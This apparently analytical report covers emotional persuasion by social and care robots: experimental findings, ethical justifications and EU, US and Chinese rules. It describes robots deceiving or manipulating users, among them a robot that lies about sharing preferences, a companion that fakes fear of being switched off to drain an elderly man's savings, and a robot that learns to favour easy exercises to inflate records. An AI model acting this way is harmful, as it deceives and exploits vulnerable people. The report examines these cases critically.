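|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 20 | "You are doing great" |
| Explained effects on health | 12 | Water is good for the blood and bones |
| Adapted to the individual | 9 | Matching exercises to an older person's abilities |
| Tried to build a bond | 9 | Showing concern when the user was tired |
| Asked the user to set a goal | 5 | Eating a certain amount of fruit next week |
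| Used humour (one way of building a bond) | 3 | Joking to put the user in a good mood |
| Appealed to reciprocity | 3 | Teaching exercises and asking the user to teach it in return |
| Scolded or taunted the user | 2 | "Can you even make it?" |

The review did not assess which strategies work, because the studies were too different to compare. There is also little evidence of lasting benefit. Of the 38 laboratory and field studies, 25 consisted of a single session, so people may have been responding to the robot's novelty. The longest study, in cardiac rehabilitation, ran for 119 sessions over three to six months. Only one study tracked health outcomes such as body mass index. Researchers have hardly tested whether a robot like Margaret's could help her for years.

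### Does a friendly robot get people to exercise more?

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, recruited 92 people and used the data from 90 of them. A Pepper robot asked each person to turn their wrist repeatedly, which is an exercise for tennis elbow. The participants had no wrist problems and knew they could stop at any time. Before the exercise, the robot had one of four short conversations with them:

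- A neutral robot talked about itself, travel in Bristol and the weather. People then did 15.1 wrist turns on average.
- An expert robot said that physiotherapists had programmed it and gave facts about tennis elbow. People did 19.5.
- A caring robot asked people how they felt about the session and responded sympathetically. People did 24.9.
- A like-minded robot asked about people's exercise preferences, such as indoors or outdoors, and always claimed to have chosen the same answers. People did 25.3.

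People did about two-thirds more wrist turns with the caring and like-minded robots than with the neutral one. The true gap may be larger, because the robot ended the session after 30 turns. The expert robot's result did not differ significantly from any of the others.

People did not rate the friendlier robots as significantly more likeable or credible, and their ratings did not predict how much they exercised. Winkle and colleagues suggest that the friendliness may have influenced people without their noticing, although the questionnaire may have been a poor way to measure opinions of a robot.

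The neutral robot may have done worst partly because it was the only one that didn't talk about exercise beforehand. The experiment lasted only one session, and nobody's health depended on the result. Still, it is good evidence that a few friendly sentences can make people do more of a dull exercise, at least once.

The like-minded robot was lying, since it had no preferences and would have agreed with any answer. The lie also added almost no benefit, because the caring robot did about as well without it. Someone who defends a deception by its results should have to show that an honest method wouldn't have worked, and here one probably would have. The caring robot wasn't entirely honest either, as it said it was looking forward to working with people. Nobody has tested whether its questions would have worked without that claim.

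### The case for a warm robot

Margaret wants to walk to the shops again, and the exercises will help her do that, so the robot is helping her stick to a goal she already has. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, allows persuasive technology to appeal to emotion as well as reason, on three conditions. It must not block the user's options or make them much harder to choose. The user must know that it is trying to influence her, and how. Its aim must match her own goals and interests. Margaret's robot could meet all three if it told her why it jokes and accepted her refusals.

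Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. But designers shouldn't assume that the user shares the robot's goal. Robots asked people to set a goal in only five of the 39 health studies. People who volunteer for an exercise study presumably want to exercise, but if Margaret's daughter ordered the robot, nobody may have asked Margaret what she wanted from it.

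Another defence is that no social robot is neutral. Ham and Spahn (2015), in *Shall I Show You Some Other Shirts Too?*, argue that designers always create social robots partly to influence people. That influence may serve a social value such as sustainability, the user's goals, or the owner's goals, such as selling products. Their case study is a robot clerk in a clothes shop whose owner might hope to sell three shirts to a customer who needs one. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every method, and Ham and Spahn ask both whether a method works and whether it respects the user's autonomy.

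A cold robot could also do harm. If Margaret skips her exercises because the robot bores her, she may fall again. Given Winkle and colleagues' results, this is a good argument for friendliness, but it is a weaker one for jokes, which only three of the 39 studies used. ANZCTR, a clinical trials registry, lists a study of whether humour improves people's interactions with a healthcare robot, but the study's participants were healthy people at a university who received no treatment.

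### Should robots nudge people to be kinder?

A nudge is a subtle attempt to change behaviour without laws or rules. For example, many cash machines return the card before the money so that people don't leave the card behind. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin consider a more controversial nudge, in which a companion robot encourages its owner to treat other people better. If a child has been watching television alone while a parent is busy working, the robot might tap the parent to draw attention to the child. It might also smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses.

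These nudges are harder to defend by appealing to a shared goal, because the parent may only want to finish working. Ordinary paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good, doesn't apply either, because the nudges are meant to benefit the child rather than the parent.

Someone must also decide what counts as better behaviour. Borenstein and Arkin use the example of John Rawls's theory of justice, which holds that inequalities are justified only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. They acknowledge that other moral theories would lead to different robot designs, since theories differ even on whether it is right to lie for someone's good.

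Borenstein and Arkin compare three levels of user control without choosing one. An opt-in robot nudges people toward kindness only if they ask it to, so kindness is their own goal. This level is the easiest to defend, but selfish people are unlikely to turn the nudging on.

An opt-out robot nudges its owner unless the owner turns the feature off. It would reach more people than an opt-in robot, because many people never change a default setting. Defaults work well for pensions, which most employees want anyway, but a robot's owner may not share the designer's view of which charities deserve money.

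With "no way out", the owner can't turn the nudges off, just as some drivers can't turn off a speed limiter. Speed limiters protect other people from serious injury, but there is no comparable justification for a robot that looks disappointed when its owner won't volunteer.

### Whose goal is it?

Borenstein and Arkin distinguish between weak and strong paternalism. Weak paternalism protects people from choices they wouldn't make if they were competent and knew more. Strong paternalism overrides a voluntary choice, as when the law makes motorcyclists wear helmets.

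The difference matters if Margaret misses her tablet three days in a row. If she forgot, a joke that reminds her is weak paternalism at most. But she may have stopped on purpose because the tablets make her dizzy. If the robot jokes and coaxes until she gives in, it works against her decision, and the dizziness could cause another fall. A sensor on the pill bottle would record the same missed doses in both cases, so the robot should ask why she missed the tablets before trying to change her mind.

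Andriella and colleagues raise the harder case of a robot whose user has diabetes and wants to eat a lot of ice lollies. They recommend that designers work out such cases in advance with users, ethicists and medical experts, but they don't offer a general rule themselves. They also warn that a robot that keeps overriding people's preferences may make them feel controlled.

Relatives and care providers may also have their own goals. Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who uses a pill bottle that lights up when a dose is due. If she agrees, the company can send her family reports on her doses. Because she depends on her family's help, she may feel unable to refuse, even though they could use the reports to decide she must move to a nursing home. The bottle helps her remember her medicine but may leave her feeling more powerless.

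Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, note that personalised robots for people with dementia can also ease the burden on caregivers. This benefit can conflict with the resident's interests. A robot that praised her for sitting quietly all afternoon would make the staff's work easier, but the inactivity might weaken her legs.

Good intentions don't ensure that designers understand what users want. Jacobs criticises a proposed golden rule for persuasive technology, which tells designers never to do to others what they wouldn't want done to themselves. The rule assumes that users are like designers. A 30-year-old engineer might enjoy hearing "well done" after every exercise, while Margaret might feel the robot was treating her like a child.

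### Could persuasion damage trust?

Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, distinguish trust in a device from trust in the people who design, produce and deploy it. Some of Winkle and colleagues' participants seem to have made the same distinction. About half thought the caring or like-minded robot's behaviour was not very or not at all genuine. But one participant didn't mind that someone had programmed the robot's concern, because the programmer presumably wanted people to feel comfortable.

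That trust could be fragile. If Margaret learned that her robot told everyone it shared their preferences, she might also doubt its advice about her tablets, and perhaps the physiotherapist who recommended the robot.

Even true statements can mislead people. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, criticises health messages that seem informative but give a distorted picture. Margaret's robot would do this if it described the benefits of her tablets and left out the dizziness.

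*Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* complains instead that persuasive technology usually gives people no reasons or arguments. Even the health robots explained how a behaviour affects health in only 12 of the 39 studies. Giving Margaret all the relevant facts would be a better basis for trust than charm, but she might then decide against the tablets. A designer who can't accept that is trying to make her obey rather than help her decide.

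### What if the robot is too agreeable?

A robot that adapts to its user may also fail her by being too accommodating. Andriella and colleagues warn that a therapy robot might choose activities people already find comfortable and avoid harder ones they need. They consider this a form of manipulation because it puts engagement with the robot ahead of the user's interests.

Suppose Margaret's robot can suggest either a seated exercise or stair practice. Out of 100 suggestions of each, she completes the seated exercise 90 times and stair practice 50 times. Each seated session gives her one unit of benefit and each stair session gives her three, so stair practice gives her 150 units and the seated exercise gives her 90. If the robot learns from how often she completes its suggestions, it will settle on the seated exercise. Margaret may like the robot more for it, and her daughter will see an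 excellent record of completed exercises.

Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots sometimes try alternatives instead of always repeating what has worked before. They would introduce changes more gradually for people who find unpredictability distressing, such as some autistic children. Margaret's robot could suggest two stairs this week and four the next. This need not conflict with the objection to paternalism, because the robot can suggest an unwelcome exercise, explain why it matters and still let her refuse.

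Too much help can also make people less capable. Andriella and colleagues argue that help is justified when it increases someone's ability to act, and becomes a problem when it replaces their judgement or effort. They cite an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, the robot seal. If Margaret relies on the robot to start every session, she may stop exercising when it breaks. Counting the exercises she does with the robot would not reveal this reliance.

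### Consent

Consent is the best justification for influencing someone like Margaret. People hire personal trainers to push them, and few would say the trainer wrongs them. Jacobs proposes that users consent separately to a technology's goals, its persuasive techniques, the ways it will interact with them and its use of their data. For each, they could answer yes, no or "more info", and change their answers at any time.

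Even if people can be adequately informed about a robot's influence, which Berzuk and colleagues doubt, they may find it hard to withdraw consent. Jacobs gives the example of someone recovering from burnout who no longer wants to use a program but fears that stopping will complicate her return to work. Persuasion can also change people so much that they no longer want what they agreed to.

Consent doesn't guarantee benefit either. Jacobs imagines Elisa, who exercises compulsively because of an eating disorder and uses a calorie-counting app that awards trophies. Elisa may share the app's goal and agree to its methods, but the trophies may make her illness worse.

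A six-year-old who needs physiotherapy can't give meaningful consent to a robot's methods, so a parent has to decide. But a parent's permission for the exercises doesn't make every technique acceptable. Few people would let the robot threaten to stop being the child's friend, even if the parent had signed a consent form.

Someone in the early stages of dementia might agree to use a robot and forget a year later that she had agreed. If she then pushes the robot away, her earlier agreement is a poor reason to continue. Jacobs relies on easy withdrawal to prevent coercion, but this doesn't protect someone who no longer knows she can withdraw. Her carers would have to treat pushing the robot away as a refusal.

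### Later endorsement

Approval after the event could justify influence that nobody agreed to beforehand. If Margaret learns in the spring how her robot worked and is glad of it, she has little reason to complain. But the designers needed to know what they were allowed to do before she could give that approval. She may also judge the robot leniently because she is attached to it.

It would be fairer to ask her after a few weeks without the robot, once someone has explained its methods. She should also be able to judge the methods separately from the results, because she might be delighted to walk to the shops again and still resent the robot for pretending to share her tastes.

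A child may not be able to make this judgement for years, and by then may approve of the robot only because they grew up with it. Someone with advanced dementia may never be able to make it. Her family can guess what she would have said, but a woman who hated fuss at 60 may enjoy a robot's praise at 85. It isn't obvious whether her carers should then follow her old opinion or her present feelings.

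### Actual benefit

Borenstein and Arkin report widespread agreement that nudging children and people with dementia is generally permissible. Benefit alone would justify too much, though it may seem the natural justification because it doesn't depend on a person's memory or understanding. For example, a robot could get a woman with dementia out of her chair by telling her that her late husband was waiting downstairs. The walk might do her good, but the lie would be cruel. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, note that the growing use of social robots in dementia care has raised concerns about deception.

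If benefit were enough to justify a robot's emotional influence, it would also justify lying to Margaret whenever a lie got her to exercise more. That would be strong paternalism, because Margaret can make her own decisions. Even if benefit could justify such paternalism, the evidence from short studies is too weak to support it.

Dignity matters as well as health. Andriella and colleagues cite evidence that some older adults find it infantilising and undignified to have a robot companion imposed on them. A child or someone with dementia may be unable to say they feel this way, and a record of completed exercises wouldn't show it.

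Designers can combine these justifications so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a robot that provides memory and thinking exercises for older adults with mild cognitive impairment. It adapts only its reminders, its encouragement and the difficulty of the exercises. It explains its recommendations and avoids emotional persuasion. Users can override it, and therapists regularly check what it has inferred about them.

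People with mild impairment may still be able to override the robot themselves. Someone with advanced dementia would need another person to override it for her, preferably someone whose workload doesn't depend on her compliance. But a rule against all emotional persuasion may be too strict if it prevents the robot from telling a joke that she enjoys and that doesn't mislead her.

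## Which laws and standards cover emotional influence by robots?

Legislators wrote most rules on emotional influence with chatbots in mind, so whether a rule covers a robot often depends on how it defines the product. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI covers robots, but only when the manipulation is likely to cause serious harm. China is planning a standard specifically for humanoid robots that would forbid them from encouraging emotional dependence.

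### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans harmful manipulation and deception, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

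In *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, favours a narrow reading of these bans because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

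The Act applies to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A robot that runs on a language model or learns from its sales fits this definition. A robot that recites a fixed list of jokes may not, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A shop could use such a robot without the ban applying, even if the jokes were manipulative.

Laboratory experiments are also exempt if researchers developed the AI solely for science. The guidelines mention studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. But the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so researchers who tested a manipulative robot in a working shop would have to comply.

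Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the robot's maker and a shop that uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
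- The decision causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

### Which techniques count?

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The guidelines' examples include images shown too briefly to notice and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. A robot uses misdirection if it times a joke's punchline so that customers miss the price.

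Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. They don't have to be hidden, since people may know what a system is doing and still be unable to resist it. The ban is therefore broader than the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence, and it could cover a companion robot that openly acts coldly when its owner says no.

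Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information. A robot without feelings that says it will be heartbroken if its owner cancels a subscription seems to qualify, although the guidelines don't discuss robots' claims about their feelings.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or through reinforcement learning. A shop robot that learned to hide the price because this raised sales could therefore fall under the ban, even if its designers only wanted it to be cheerful. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation, as long as the provider took suitable steps against any likely serious harm.

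### When has a robot distorted a decision?

To be prohibited, a technique must substantially reduce someone's ability to decide for themselves. The European Commission's guidelines contrast this with "lawful persuasion", which appeals to "reason and emotions" while explaining the system's objectives and how it works (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). A robot may therefore appeal to feelings as well as reason. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission also considers personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative".

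The guidelines take their test for a distorted decision from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's law against misleading and aggressive selling. Authorities only have to prove that a practice was likely to change the choice of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant, even if they can't prove that it changed anyone's choice. Even accurate information can be misleading if the seller presents it in a way that distorts the decision.

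The average consumer is a poor standard for judging a robot that adapts to each person. If a robot learned that one customer buys more after a long chat about her late husband, asking how an average customer would have responded wouldn't help. The guidelines allow authorities to look at the specific person in such cases.

### How much harm is significant?

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, its seriousness depends on factors including how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

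However, they also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. If robots served a million customers a day and their jokes made one in a hundred overpay by one euro, they would bring in an extra €3.65 million a year. But no customer would lose enough in any one purchase for the harm to be significant, so the ban probably wouldn't apply.

Consumer law fits that robot better, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. It treats hiding important information, or giving it in an unclear or untimely way, as misleading if this is likely to affect a purchase. A joke that drowns out the price might well count as misleading. The directive doesn't cover a robot that only coaxes someone to exercise, since nobody is selling anything.

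Suppose Henry is 79, widowed and has €20,000 in savings. His companion robot says that it is terrified of being switched off and that only regular purchases will keep it safe. Henry spends €18,000 over a year. This probably breaks the ban, because the robot told him something false to get his money, he would not have spent it otherwise, and he lost 90% of his savings. The guidelines give a similar example of a chatbot whose advertisements exploit users' emotional dependency to push them into very harmful financial decisions.

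If the robot had made no such claims and Henry had bought €18,000 of clearly priced upgrades because he enjoyed its company, he would have lost just as much. But the seller could argue that the robot used no banned technique and that Henry made an informed decision. An authority would then have to find out how the robot's designers encouraged those purchases.

| Case | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? | Likely result |
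|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke, then accurate facts about the coffee | No | No | No | Allowed |
| A punchline that covers the price of the coffee | Yes | Possibly | No | Outside the ban, but possibly unlawful under consumer law |
| A punchline that covers the terms of a ruinous loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| A companion that goes quiet for an evening after its owner refuses a coffee | Possibly | Possibly | Probably not | Outside the ban |
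| A companion that drains Henry's savings by pretending to be afraid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |

The ban could cover the quiet companion if the harm built up. In another of the guidelines' examples, a companionship app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. Psychological harm may accumulate over time and be hard to see at first, so an authority would have to consider more than a single evening.

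The ban can also apply when a provider has good intentions. The guidelines describe a chatbot that is meant to keep people healthy but exploits their vulnerabilities and pushes some into exercising dangerously hard. The ban applies if someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result and the provider did nothing to prevent it. The same reasoning could apply to a care robot that coaxes Margaret into taking tablets that make her dizzy, if its makers ignored the risk that she would fall.

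### Vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) is easier to apply in one respect, because it doesn't require any particular technique. It also doesn't mention an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The system must still exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", and thereby distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

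Henry's age could bring his case under this ban too. The ban could also cover a robot that sold expensive insurance to a woman with dementia, even if it told her nothing false. A lonely man of 45 would have a weaker case, because loneliness isn't on the list. It is unclear whether it would count as a social situation, since the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. He would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

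The Act also requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Its rules on emotion recognition cover inferring from a smile that someone is amused, but not simply detecting the smile. A robot like the one at Augsburg University, which learned jokes by watching people's faces, could therefore be a high-risk system if a company sold it. In a school or workplace, inferring emotions in this way would be illegal except for medical or safety reasons.

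### The proposed EU KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no law specifically about AI companions. On 17 September, the European Commission proposed specific rules for them as part of a wider law on children and digital services (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on the proposal before it became law.

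Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This is much broader than the AI Act's ban, because a regulator would only have to show that the design was likely to make children dependent, not that a child had made a bad decision or suffered significant harm.

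The proposal doesn't ban warmth itself, so the difficulty is deciding when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh places the grey area where a chatbot acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Several of the clingy goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues tested would fall there. A toy robot that tells a child one joke at bedtime probably would not, but one that begged to tell "just one more" every night might. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots could no longer act as minors' "human friends".

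Article 14 would also limit memory. By default, a system could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. The Commission reasons that a system with a lasting memory collects sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. There is some experimental support for targeting memory, since Vonschallen and colleagues found that information about users, including earlier conversations, made an agent more persuasive. Roeingh shows why the exception matters with the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one night. A system that has forgotten them by morning could miss vital context.

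Providers would have to assess the risks before launching a product and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. Children under 13 could have access only through tools their parents control, according to Galissaire (2026) in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*.

The rules could also affect adults. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the duties apply by default unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. If Margaret's robot came under Article 14 and nobody had checked her age, it might not be allowed to keep a record from one day to the next of which exercise hurt her knee, unless that counted as a safety matter.

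Whether Article 14 covers robots depends on how courts and regulators apply its definitions of "AI companion" and "general conversational chatbot", and Roeingh expects the boundaries of these categories to be hard to predict. None of the duties depends on whether the system has a body, so a toy robot that chats through a language model could plausibly come under them. Paro, which makes seal noises and doesn't talk, probably would not. The authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise companions and chatbots.

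### Fairness and toy safety

The EU is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which should address manipulative design more generally, including designs aimed at adults. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that existing EU law is insufficient for AI companions and makes three proposals for the new act. In late September, Galissaire still described the act as forthcoming. Telos' *Protecting children's minds*, an opinion piece, expects the Commission to present its draft in December and Parliament to work on it through 2027. It is not yet clear how the act would treat a sales robot that jokes with customers.

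The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from 1 August 2030, covers products for children under 14 to play with. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* notes that it applies to AI only when a company builds it into a physical toy, so it would cover a joking robot rabbit but not the same character in an app. Makers of connected toys will have to assess risks to children's mental health, which could include distress when a toy pleads with a child to stay.

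The regulation contains no new rules on AI and refers to the AI Act instead. MediaLaws' *Playing by the Rules* explains that the AI Act classifies an AI toy as high-risk when toy law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The maker must then also manage risks and meet transparency requirements. Toy law offers no comparable protection to users of a robot made for older people, even if it looks and behaves exactly like the toy.

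### American state laws

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. As passed in 2025, it covers AI systems that converse in natural language, respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't require a screen. The law exempts stand-alone voice-assistant speakers unless they sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir users' emotions. A talking companion robot does both, so it appears to be covered.

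SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also regularly remind them that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law doesn't forbid robots from flattering people or making them feel guilty.

California extended its rules on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The law also requires documented risk assessments and restricts advertising, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. The advertising limits could affect a companion robot that recommends its maker's coffee to a child.

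New York went further in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies may not offer minors features that build emotional dependency or pretend to be human. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the 12 restricted features include simulated emotions and the use of things a child confided earlier. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the list also covers "flattery or sycophancy". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and each violation can cost up to $25,000.

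The New York law applies to generative AI that people can talk to "via writing or sound", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A robot that speaks through a language model seems to fit this definition, but one that plays recorded jokes or communicates only by wagging its tail does not.

Chatbots that only give customers information about a business's products are exempt, provided they can't respond on other topics. The coffee robot that begins with a joke about Monday mornings may not qualify if it can also chat about Mondays. Without the exemption, the robot could still tell the joke unless it involved one of the restricted features, but the company would have to check customers' ages before letting the robot use any of those features.

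Several of the earlier cases would be judged differently under the New York bill if the user were a child. If a language-model robot said "good choice" about every snack, that might count as prohibited flattery, though Popular AI raises the question of where ordinary encouragement ends and such flattery begins. A robot that acted sad when a child put it away would more clearly violate the bill. Brinsa notes that the bill's sponsor specifically described chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users feel guilty and stay longer. Neither robot would violate the bill if the company had established that the user was an adult.

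A US House bill, *119 HR 8382*, would ban the manufacture and sale of children's toys and care products with built-in AI chatbots. The ban would apply regardless of how the chatbot affected the child, so it would cover even a toy robot whose chatbot only told harmless jokes.

### China's rules for robots

China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. Developers of robots for vulnerable users, such as children, older people or disabled people, should guard against emotional manipulation, "improper inducement" and too much reliance on the robot, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). All intelligent robots should also carry markers that show what they are, and people should be able to stop them when necessary.

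These guidelines cover robots of any shape, so they would apply to a furry companion as well as a humanoid. They also don't require significant harm to apply. A toy that offered to tell a child a joke in exchange for a friend's secret could be an example of improper inducement, and Henry's robot is an even clearer one, although the ministry would have to define the term more precisely.

Two days later, the industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. It has not yet written the standard. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describe a consultation on the plan to draw it up, open from 3 to 9 December. The standard would require humanoids to:

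- remind people that they are robots for as long as they are switched on;
- limit excessive emotional companionship;
- ask the user to confirm before any intimate physical contact;
- have a one-touch switch that turns off their emotional mode;
- avoid inducing users to become emotionally dependent.

The ethics standard is one of nine mandatory humanoid standards the ministry has proposed. The others cover areas such as electrical safety and data. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. The rules would apply to UBTech's own U1 companions.

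A switch would help an owner whose companion robot withdraws its warmth after a refusal, because they could turn off the emotional display and keep the robot's practical functions. It would help less when a joke distracts a customer from the price, because the customer would have no reason to use it. The standard also wouldn't cover Paro or a robot puppy, because neither is humanoid.

China has separate rules for online services that imitate human personality. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published them in draft in December 2025. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing addiction a design goal. Companion services also had to let users leave easily, which would rule out many of the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in apps.

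### Robot ethics standards

Engineers also have voluntary standards. The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. It advises designers to look for ethical hazards, such as deception and addiction to a robot, as they would for sharp edges or faulty wiring, and then reduce the risk. A designer following it would have to consider Henry's attachment before selling the robot, but the guide sets no legal penalty for ignoring the problem.

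The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began a project called P7008 on "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems. Its description of a nudge includes open or hidden suggestions designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This description covers the opening joke, the grapefruit joke and the kitchen robot's praise. The P in P7008 marks it as a draft project rather than a finished standard.

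### The rules compared

| Rule | What it covers | Trigger | Does it reach physical robots? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems, with users of any age | Manipulative technique, distorted decision and significant harm | Yes, if the robot counts as an AI system | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | AI systems that exploit age, disability or social or economic situation | Distorted behaviour and significant harm | Yes, if the robot counts as an AI system | In force |
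| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Selling to consumers | Unfair practice likely to affect a purchase | Yes | In force |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | AI companions and chatbots that minors can use | Design likely to create emotional dependency | Plausibly, if they converse | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative design in digital products | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | In preparation |
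| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Toys for children under 14 | Risk to health, including mental health | Yes | Applies from 1 August 2030 |
| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Being a companion chatbot, with extra duties for minors | Apparently, if they converse | SB 243 in force; SB 1119 signed on 10 September 2026 |
| New York S9051B | Generative AI used by minors or people of unchecked age | Any of 12 restricted features | Apparently, if they converse | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
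| US House bill HR 8382 | Children's toys and care products | A built-in AI chatbot | Yes | Bill |
| China's science ministry guidelines | Research and development of intelligent robots | Over-reliance, emotional manipulation or improper inducement of vulnerable people | Yes | Issued on 30 November 2026 |
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Humanoid robots | Inducing dependence or lacking an emotional-mode switch, among others | Yes, but only humanoids | Consultation on the plan to write it, 3 to 9 December |
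| BS 8611 | Design and use of robots | An ethical hazard | Yes | Published, voluntary |
| IEEE P7008 | Nudging by robots and other autonomous systems | An attempt to influence behaviour or emotions | Yes | Draft project |

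## Should the law restrict humour, warmth and approval in robots?

People disagree about whether the law should limit how companies use a robot's charm, for example to sell upgrades or to keep lonely people talking. Hardly anyone wants to stop robots from telling jokes. Most of this debate is about chatbots, but much of it applies equally to robots that talk.

### Why regulate?

Hartzog (2015), in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, argues that people are vulnerable to robots because they easily grow attached to them. He retells a story about an American military test of a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg with each explosion. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he couldn't bear to watch the robot drag itself along on its last leg. Nobody designed that robot to be lovable, so a companion robot with big eyes and a gentle voice should arouse such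 feelings much more easily.

The colonel's pity did change a decision, but this is only one anecdote. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) also favours regulation, but reports that users of companion chatbots typically know the program isn't a person and help decide how close the relationship becomes. Many people in the robot experiments refused the robot's requests. This argument therefore supports rules against tactics that many people fail to resist more than it supports treating every user as helpless.

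Robotics researchers also worry about whose interests a robot serves. HRI Value Compass reports a common concern that robots will promote products or behaviour that benefit their manufacturers, and that children and older people may not notice. Fraser and colleagues add that a company that controls millions of people's companions has power over all those people through their relationships with the companions.

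Every seller has its own interests, and customers will probably abandon a robot whose tactics annoy them. They may stay with one that works against them without annoying them. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the reply that kept users talking longest didn't make them more likely to want to quit. Leaving also gets harder with time, since someone who replaces a robot after three years must start again with one that knows nothing about them.

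Children and isolated people may be most at risk. COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of the French research agency CNRS, accepts that attachment to social robots can have benefits but fears it could also lead to emotional dependence, manipulation and withdrawal from other people. It wants designers to build in safeguards from the start. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* cites figures from the nonprofit Common Sense Media that a third of American teenagers already describe AI chatbots as a source of friendship or emotional support.

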